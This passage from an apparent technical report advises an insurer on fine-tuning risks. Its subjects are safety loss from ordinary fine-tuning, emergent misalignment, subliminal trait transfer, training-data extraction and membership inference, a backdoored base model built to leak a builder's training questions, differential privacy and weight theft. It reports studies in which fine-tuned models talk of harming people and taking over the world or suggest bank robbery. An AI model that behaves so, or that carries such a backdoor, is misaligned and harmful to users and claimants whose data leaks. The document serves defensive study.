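A customer of a hosted model never opens the weights file, so the host bears the risk of malicious code inside it. Most of the detection methods above need the weights, so the customer cannot use them and can only send prompts and study the answers. It could still try candidate triggers one at a time, as in *ToxScreen*, but would have to pay for every answer. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download models are typically in a similar position, because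 they cannot see the training data or compare the weights with the originals.

That is too pessimistic about access, since a builder has the file and some of these methods need little else, but it may be realistic about skill. The insurer's one machine-learning engineer could run the code that Haselhorst and colleagues have published, but would then have to decide whether a high score for questions about flood damage meant a backdoor or an unusual training set.

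A repository could do this work once for everybody. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for large collections of models, and it needs neither extra training nor a second model for comparison. If Hugging Face or an independent laboratory scanned a popular base model and published the result with the file's hash, the insurer's engineer could compare hashes in a few minutes to confirm that the insurer's copy matches the scanned file.

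## Can fine-tuning make a model less safe by accident?

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with the base model, the training files or the software. When the insurer trains the model on old claims letters, it changes weights that the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on. The letters contain no such refusals, so training on them doesn't reinforce that behaviour and may weaken it.

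The threat matrix lists attacks, so it has no row for fine-tuning that makes a model less safe by accident. An insurer could work through all 18 rows and still deploy an assistant that helps a claims handler frighten a claimant into dropping a valid claim. The provider's original model would probably have refused to help.

### Ordinary data and lost refusals

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, with about 15,000 examples, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%.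 Fraud and economic harm, both relevant to an insurer, were among the categories where safety weakened most consistently.

Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe even though its weights never left OpenAI's machines. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) concluded in a policy brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. People can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately, so platforms screen the tuning jobs that customers submit.

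Newer models can lose their refusals after much less training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, going over them five times in batches of 20. After those 25 updates, the model gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of harmful instructions, up from 6.2%. With 100 Dolly examples instead, the rate rose to 66.9%. A version of the model given extra safety training on 10,000 refusals beforehand still went from 0% to 59.6%.

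Some of these models also lost general knowledge. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the fully tuned Llama's score on a multiple-choice general-knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A builder would presumably notice that and discard the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more worrying. After 100 examples, its knowledge score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

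Canada's National Research Council got much milder results in work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters on tasks with checkable answers and picked the settings that gave the best accuracy, as a builder normally would. They then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions. Several models stayed about as safe as before, and some became safer.

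| Source | Base model | Training data | Weights trained | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | All | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | All | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | Adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | Adapter | 6.2% | 44.8% |
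| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | Adapter | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 7,473 maths problems | Adapter | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8,500 science questions | Adapter | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8,500 science questions | Adapter | 27.0% | 14.2% |

The three teams used different automated judges, so changes within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. Those changes may also depend on the settings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on the same collection of maths problems caused substantial safety loss, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a rise of under two percentage points.

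The insurer's 20,000 letters seem closer to Alpaca's answers than to the maths problems, because they are free text. There are also four times as many letters as there were examples in the Alpaca run that took Llama to 44.8%. However, all these models are small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones are as fragile.

### Why refusals break so easily

Guo and colleagues argue that training leaves the model's recognition of a harmful request mostly intact but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. When a model is about to begin its answer, it gives every possible next token a score. They compared tokens that typically begin a refusal with tokens that typically begin a helpful answer:

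margin = highest score of a refusing token − highest score of a complying token

A positive margin favours refusal. In the Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, the margin was positive before the Alpaca training and negative afterwards. The refusing tokens still gained in score from layer to layer, however, and copying the final layer's signals from the safe model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin. Starting each answer with words like "I'm sorry" cut the same model's unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the weights. This was less effective on a Llama with only 256 extra safety examples, where 34.9% of answers were still unsafe.

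*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that learning the task and staying safe pull the weights in conflicting directions. This conflict does not seem to be the only cause. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least, over half its answers to harmful instructions were still unsafe, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples. Removing the files that conflict most may therefore limit the damage, but it might not keep the insurer's model safe. An ordinary content filter would not find those files either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless-looking examples pass the filters that catch toxic ones.

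Unfamiliar material seems to reduce safety more than the training procedure itself does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on 14,624 questions from Dolly or Alpaca, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less. The insurer can't make much use of this, because its purpose in fine-tuning is to teach the model how the insurer's handlers write.

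### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it complies with harmful requests. It can also cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow, flawed task gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and others discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model's answers on other subjects then included talk of harming people and taking over the world, while those of a control model trained on secure code did not.

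The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that the discoverers of the effect had picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions the discoverers had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and trained control models on correct answers. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme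 and counterfeiting.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two runs of each. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly worse after insecure code in both runs. Three others were worse in one run, and seven were worse in neither.

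Fine-tuning on bad advice affects smaller models more than fine-tuning on bad code does, so an insurer's 8-billion-parameter model could still become misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was fine-tuned on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

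Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal signals before and after training and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona", which also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Their explanation is that the pre-training data contained many villains, and training on bad advice makes the model answer more like one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two further kinds of explanation, based on the intent implied by the training data and on the training process, and describes the question as open.

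Some of the effect may come from superficial features of the data. In the initial experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples corrected a misaligned model almost at once. But the good and bad answers differed in length, and when the researchers evened out the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared.

The insurer should worry if its old letters contain a steady pattern of bad answers, such as plausible but false reasons for refusing valid claims. The evidence on human-written text is somewhat reassuring. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while generated questions and answers based on the same pages did. But the two sets differed in format as well as authorship, and the insurer's human-written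 pairs of claims and replies are closer in format to the generated set.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Builders often fill gaps in their training data with text from another model. The insurer might have few letters about flooded boats and generate 500 more. Alex Cloud and others showed in 2025 that such text can carry a trait of the model that wrote it, even when the text seems unrelated to that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

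*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency towards misalignment. The teacher then generates unrelated output, often lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and a control student on numbers from a model without the trait. They then ask both students neutral questions, such as which animal they like best. If the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does, the trait has passed through the numbers.

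Filtering does not prevent this. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the original researchers' format filter removed 23–38% of the number data, yet the trait still transferred. A builder may also look for the wrong trait. In the favourite-colour experiments in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a related colour more than for the original colour.

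In the original experiments, the trait passed on when teacher and student started from the same base model. This suggested that generating data with a model from a different family would be a simple precaution. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) casts doubt on that. In small Pythia and OLMo models, preferences passed from teachers to students that had started from different random weights. The OLMo teachers and students had also been pre-trained on different text. Nobody seems to have shown this for the large models that companies use to generate data.

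*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes, disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and could disappear when they left out the standing instructions used in training. The effect still matters for the insurer because training an adapter is its cheapest option.

The most plausible danger for the insurer is using last year's tuned assistant to write training examples for this year's. If last year's assistant had become misaligned, a handler could read all 500 boat letters it wrote and find nothing wrong. The insurer should therefore safety-test both the model that generates the data and the model that learns from it.

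### How well the remedies work

Safety examples, which show the model refusing harmful requests, have worked better when added after fine-tuning than during it. Qi and colleagues mixed them into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 examples reduced the rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues added a short round of safety training at the end. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same after training on 5,000. This extra round had little effect on most other abilities, though one fully tuned Llama model lost more than 10 percentage points on a reading test. The two teams used different models, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

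A short round of further training may also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in their insecure-code model with about 200 harmless examples. The finding about answer lengths is a reason to test such a repair on answers of different lengths. *Activation Oracles* (2025) included ordinary conversations in the training data from the start, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

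Training fewer weights helps most when there is little data. Llama trained with an adapter on 100 Alpaca examples was no less safe than before. After 5,000 examples, 44.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 71.2% when all its weights were trained. A variant called SafeLoRA compares the provider's model before and after safety training to find which directions of change matter for safety, then adjusts the adapter to fit them. The builder needs both versions of the weights, which not every provider publishes.

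Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA's effects on accuracy and safety varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths problems, the most accurate SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The safest version cut them to 2.5% but lost almost 19 points. On science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen3-8B less accurate and less safe.

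Stopping training early takes fewer resources. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was still aligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. They could not save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. However, prompts may still be able to trigger the misaligned behaviour. When the researchers used hostile prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites similar limits for other remedies, some of which left misbehaviour that particular prompts could still trigger.

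A copy of the model saved early in fine-tuning may refuse fewer harmful requests than one saved later. In the Canadian experiments, harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes over the data and decreased in later ones. The insurer should therefore save several copies and test them all.

Fine-tuning a model does not change separate filters that check its inputs and outputs, but the quality of these filters varies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful answers. The best tool for requests flagged 17% of them, and the best for answers flagged 27%. GPT-4, given detailed instructions, flagged all 100 examples, so a capable model can be a much better filter than those tools. Even a good filter might pass a polite letter that gives a claimant a false reason for refusing their claim.

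### Testing after every run

The provider's published safety results describe the base model, so the insurer has to repeat the tests on its tuned version. Results can also differ between versions tuned on the same data. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same Dolly data five times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The insurer should therefore test the exact copy it intends to deploy, and ask each question several times because answers from a single copy vary too.

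The choice of questions can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' maths-trained Llama looked much safer than the original on one public set of harmful questions and less safe on another. An average can also hide a serious failure, as *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out. Suppose D is the loss of safety on one question and t is the largest loss the insurer will accept. The average guarantees only that:

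share of questions with D ≥ t ≤ average D ÷ t

If the average loss is 0.02 and the limit is 0.2, up to 10% of the questions could still be over the limit. In a test with 440 questions, that would be 44 failures, and all of them might concern fraud. The insurer should therefore look at the results for each category separately.

Someone also has to read a sample of the answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Many of those answers were a single letter, because the model had learned to reply to everything that way, and the automated judge had marked them as unsafe. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety to catch such nonsense, and rewriting the test questions in the format the model will handle in use. For the insurer, that means writing harmful requests as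 claims, such as a manager's note asking for a letter that invents a policy exclusion.

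## Can a model reveal the data it was trained on?

A language model can repeat parts of its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and medical details. When an insurer fine-tunes a model on its claim files, the risk depends mainly on how often a detail appears in the files, how many times training goes over them, how many weights the training changes and who can query the finished model.

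### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

*Memorisation* is a model's storing of training passages in a way that lets it reproduce them. A correct continuation does not prove memorisation, because the model may have guessed. "We are sorry to hear about your" will often lead to "accident" even in a model that never trained on a claims letter. One definition in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by comparing models. In simplified form it is:

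memorisation of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score measures how well a model predicts the passage x. The two averages are almost the same for a stock phrase. If they differ widely for a policy number that appears in only one letter, the models learned the number from that letter.

*Extraction* means recovering a training passage by prompting the model. The attacker usually supplies the text that comes before the secret and lets the model continue. He must be able to send prompts and read the answers, and knowing the document's wording helps. Someone who knows that the insurer's letters begin with a name followed by "policy number" could type a claimant's name and see which number comes next.

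*Membership inference* determines whether a record was in the training data. The attacker needs the record itself and usually also the probability that the model assigns to each token, which many chat programs don't display. An attacker who already holds a patient's medical letter would learn only that the letter was in the training data, and therefore that the patient had made a claim.

### Repeated details and repeated passes

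Noor, Lyu and Jiang (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026) planted 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) in a training set of about 83,000 examples, with each secret appearing between 1 and 50 times. They trained adapters for four small models with three passes over the data, then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in its answer.

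Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16.4% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% at 20 times. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none at ten copies and 61.7% at 50. To check that repetition caused the difference, the researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It revealed none at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten. These rates may be higher than an insurer would see, because part of the training taught the models to pick out and repeat personal details.

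Each time a secret appears during training, the model's weights shift slightly towards reproducing it. If the data contains ten copies and training makes three passes, this happens 30 times. Pre-training usually goes over most documents only a few times and mixes them with trillions of other tokens. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, so each private file has more influence on the model.

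A claimant who wrote to the insurer once is therefore much safer than one whose dispute produced 30 letters with the same phone number in each. The people with the longest files may also have the most serious injuries.

The closest real case to the insurer's comes from Yale, where Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 hospital records to suggest diagnoses (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025). When they prompted the model with parts of those records, its answers contained 3,192 items of protected health information that matched the originals. About 69% were dates or ages, which are easier to guess than names, but 901 were names.

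The model repeated its training records more often when the prompt was longer. It produced a run of 30 matching tokens in 2.3% of its answers when given 50 tokens of a record, and in 28.2% when given 500. The original model, which had not been trained on the records, did so in 7.2% of its answers with the longer prompt, so some of the matches were standard medical wording.

Stopping training early helps only up to a point. In a different version of the same model, a medical one trained for up to ten passes, the share of answers with such a run had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the share was 7.5%. Three more passes raised the share to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse.

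Diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right, can also leak training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that extraction from one such model, LLaDA-8B, had a precision near zero before fine-tuning. After five passes over emails from the energy company Enron, precision was between 18% and 35%, depending on the method.

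### Finding out whether a letter was in the training set

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a tuned model with its base model. They look only at tokens that the tuned model predicts wrongly. If a model already gives the right token a probability of 0.95, training has little left to correct. If the probability is 0.05, training pushes it up strongly, often without making it the model's first choice. The score for a text is:

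score = P ÷ N

P is the sum of the increases in the correct token's log probability at these positions, and N is the sum of the decreases. A high score suggests that the text was in the training set. The attacker runs the text through each model once and does not need to train anything.

The researchers tuned models on 10,000 passages, with up to three passes, and tested them on another 10,000 as well. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged either 1% or 0.1% of texts that were not in the training set. The table gives the share of training texts they found in XSum, a collection of news articles:

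| Base model | Weights trained | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | All | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Adapter | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | All | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | Adapter | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | All | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Adapter | 17.6% | 4.3% |

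Training an adapter protected every model, though less so as the models grew. The protection also varied with the data. On AG News, another news collection, the attack identified 46.7% of the training texts in a Llama-2 model with an adapter, with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a separate test on a fully tuned GPT-2-XL, the attack identified 54.1% of the training texts after just one pass over the data and 90.2% after three.

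False alarms matter because most letters an attacker could try will not be in the training set. Suppose he has 10,000 medical letters, and the insurer trained on 100 of them. Against a fully tuned Llama-2, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, he would correctly flag about 98 letters and wrongly flag about 10. Against the adapter, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, he would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 99.

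Attacks on large pre-trained models have been much less successful. Ilić and colleagues note that they often fail, and that apparent successes often arose because the training texts differed from the comparison texts in other ways. OWASP rates membership inference as typically a low or zero risk for generative models. That rating therefore suits a pre-trained model better than one that an insurer has fully tuned on 20,000 files.

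A membership test cannot replace an extraction test. Noor and colleagues checked whether a recent membership score could predict which secrets a model would reveal. Across the models trained without full privacy protection, its predictions scored 0.544, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The insurer should plant some invented policy numbers in its own training data, at realistic frequencies, and then try to extract them.

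### A base model designed to collect a builder's data

The maker of a downloaded base model normally doesn't see the data a builder trains it on. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dishonest maker can extract that data later. Before release, the maker trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data that start with a given word. After a builder fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from the builder's data instead.

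In tests on models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, the attackers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training questions exactly, and up to 94.9% when they knew every opening word used in the questions. With the same instruction, they recovered 39.6% of the questions from a Qwen2.5-7B model with the backdoor and 9.1% from one that had not been tampered with. Training only an adapter did not stop the attack, and extra training passes could strengthen it.

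For the insurer, the "questions" are the claims, which contain most of the medical details. But the attack requires access to the tuned model and a large number of answers, and the insurer can restrict both. The maker can easily question a public chatbot, but would find it difficult to question an internal assistant. In the realistic test, the attackers collected 2,000 answers for each of 50 opening words, or 100,000 in total. A limit on requests per user would make it hard to collect that many unnoticed.

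According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack also relies on the model being trained to predict the question as well as the answer, which is the default in several popular training programs, including Hugging Face's TRL. The insurer can change this setting so that the model learns to predict only the handlers' replies. This should protect much of what claimants wrote, though not details that a handler repeated in the reply. Looking for the backdoor is less promising, because the secret instruction can be a string of nonsense that nobody would think to try.

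### One medical letter, retrieved or learned

Suppose a doctor writes a letter stating that a claimant has a damaged disc in her back and a history of alcohol dependence. The person handling her claim needs the letter, but a colleague who settles windscreen claims does not.

With retrieval, the letter remains a separate document. When the windscreen handler asks about similar cases, the software can check his permissions and leave the letter out of the model's input. When the insurer no longer needs the letter, it deletes the document and its index entry, so later searches cannot find it. The insurer also has to deal with backups and any copies in a host's logs, but it knows which document to look for.

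Fine-tuning spreads the letter across small changes to many weights, mixed with the changes from every other file. Both handlers use the same weights, and the insurer cannot apply the letter's access permissions to them. Deleting the letter does not change the weights. The insurer could train a separate adapter for each team. This would keep injury claims out of the windscreen team's model, but everyone in the injury team would still share one adapter.

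Retrieval without a permission check is more likely than fine-tuning to expose this letter. The retrieval software would give the windscreen handler the exact text, whereas a model trained on a single copy would probably not reproduce it. Wang and colleagues warn that users can write prompts to steal information from a retrieval system's documents, so the insurer cannot rely on the model to check permissions.

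Fine-tuning and retrieval also suit different purposes. An insurer can fine-tune a model on letters with the personal details removed to teach it the house style, and use retrieval for the facts of each claim.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Chance plays a part in training, so the same files can produce slightly different models. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes O:

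P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or removing one record therefore changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and the factor grows quickly:

ε = 1: e^1 ≈ 2.7

ε = 8: e^8 ≈ 2,980

The same formula limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of the letters that were not in the training set, then with ε = 1 it can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of those that were. With ε = 8 the formula gives 2,980%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the formula does not guarantee it.

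The usual method changes the way training adjusts the weights. Ordinary training averages the corrections from a batch of examples. Private training first shortens each example's correction to a maximum length C, then adds random noise:

update = (sum of shortened corrections + noise) ÷ number of examples in the batch

Shortening stops one unusual letter from moving the weights very far, and the noise hides the movement that remains. Shortening without the noise is unreliable. Noor and colleagues found that it reduced extraction at ten copies from 64.4% to almost nothing for Llama-3.2-1B, but for Gemma-3-1B at 50 copies, extraction rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

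When the researchers also added noise, at ε = 5, they extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts across the four models. This is better than the formal guarantee, which covers only one training example. Its ε is multiplied by the number of copies, so a phone number that appears 50 times would have a formal ε of 250. Stronger attacks might therefore still succeed. An insurer that wants to protect claimants rather than single files has to limit how many files each claimant contributes, or calculate the guarantee per person.

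### The price of private training

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy throughout pre-training. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text, and detected no memorisation.

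VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size without private training. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

Training also took an estimated 3.2×10^23 FLOP, about three times what the European Commission considers typical for a model of this size. It ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per step, or roughly 53 trillion tokens in total. The estimate assumes six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out the extra work of handling each example's correction separately. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this extra work makes training take much more memory and time than ordinary training.

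*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a less favourable result from an independent test. VaultGemma exactly completed 7.6% of 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. This is consistent with the guarantee, because VaultGemma's makers count each copy of a repeated sequence separately. Five copies therefore raise ε from 2 to 10 and the factor from about 7 to about 22,000.

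Private pre-training does not protect data that a builder adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning by Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma revealed 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. Private fine-tuning prevented this but made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4% and Gemma-2-2B from 86.5% to 73.8%. VaultGemma fell to 32.4%, about the same as guessing. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of passes for every method, so settings chosen for private training might have reduced accuracy less.

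Adding privacy noise to retrieval also reduces accuracy. In *ScoreShield* (2026), which adds noise to the similarity scores used in retrieval, Gemma3-12B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 39.4% at ε = 1. It recovered to 55.0% at ε = 100 and δ = 0.01, but the privacy guarantee is then meaningless in practice, because it depends on e^ε and e^100 has 44 digits.

Whether private fine-tuning is worth the loss depends on who might attack. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* objects that private fine-tuning protects against someone who holds the weights, while users of a deployed model see only its answers. This objection is strong for an assistant that only 200 handlers can question, but weaker if the insurer also worries about theft of the weights or plans to share the model with other insurers.

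### Cleaning files, filtering answers and unlearning

The cheapest way for the insurer to reduce the risk is to remove duplicates and personal details before training. Deleting repeated copies of a letter reduces how often the model is trained on its contents, but does not help when the same phone number appears in 30 different letters. The insurer should therefore also replace names, numbers and addresses with placeholders.

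Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's answers and found 30 pieces of protected information that their automatic detection tool had missed. They found another 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of protected information, including substance use, family relationships and unusual treatments. Such details can identify a claimant without naming her, as they can in prompts sent to a host.

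An output filter checks the model's answer before anyone sees it. A filter that blocks exact copies of training text is easy to build but misses altered copies. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of Diwan and colleagues' passages exactly, and 18.1% when up to a fifth of the tokens could differ. A stricter rule would work better for the insurer: hold back any letter that contains a name, phone number or policy number from outside the current claim. This would catch a stranger's phone number, but not a description of her injury.

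*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if a record had never been in its training data. Further training on other material does not reliably do this. Li and colleagues compared the passages a medical model could reproduce before and after fine-tuning on new questions, and up to 87% were the same. Sinha and colleagues also warn that private fine-tuning does not erase what a base model has memorised.

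A model may also retain a text that it has stopped producing. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT produced pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training after researchers fine-tuned it through its public interface. An insurer therefore cannot conclude that the claimant's letter is gone from its model just because the model gives no answer when asked about her.

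The insurer can be certain only if it discards the tuned weights and fine-tunes the base model again without her file. Three passes over the remaining files would take one processor about two hours, so the insurer could collect deletion requests and retrain every month, unless the law requires it to act sooner. It would have to repeat its safety tests each time and delete the old weights, including backups. A builder that pre-trained its own model could not retrain it for every request, because each run takes too much computation.

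## How are training data and model weights stolen?

An attacker who breaks into the insurer's training server can copy all 20,000 claim files at once, which is far quicker than extracting details from the finished model by querying it. The server also holds several other files worth stealing, most of which did not exist before the insurer began training the model.

### What a thief could take

The claims system can check and record who opens each file. But a training set usually sits in one folder that the training software reads from start to finish, so anyone who can open the folder can read everything in it.

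Training also produces *checkpoints*, copies of the model that the software saves at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. The insurer might also keep them because an earlier copy may be safer than the final one. Each checkpoint may contain the same memorised phone numbers as the finished model, and people easily forget about it after the project ends.

The insurer's test set is also easy to overlook. A thief could learn from its planted instructions which tricks the insurer tests for, then invent others.

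The valuable part of the insurer's model is what the claim files added to the public base model. If the insurer trained an adapter, all of that is in one small file. A fraudster with the adapter could rewrite a false claim hundreds of times on his own computer until the model recommended payment, then submit only that version, so the insurer would see a single ordinary claim. He could also question the model without limit to try to extract memorised details.

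A very large model gets some protection from its size, because copying it takes time and someone may notice. The insurer's 16-gigabyte model gets almost none:

16 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 128 seconds

The table compares other files at the same speed and at one hundredth of that speed. Its figures are based on four characters per token for the claim files, and on an adapter for 128 tables of weights, each like the one in the earlier LoRA example.

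| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The insurer's full tuned model | 16 gigabytes | 128 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| The 20,000 claim files as plain text | About 40 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | 32 seconds |
| The adapter | About 34 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | 27 seconds |

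An alarm for large transfers might catch someone copying the full model, but it would probably miss the theft of the claim files, which would harm claimants the most.

### Breaking in where the model is trained

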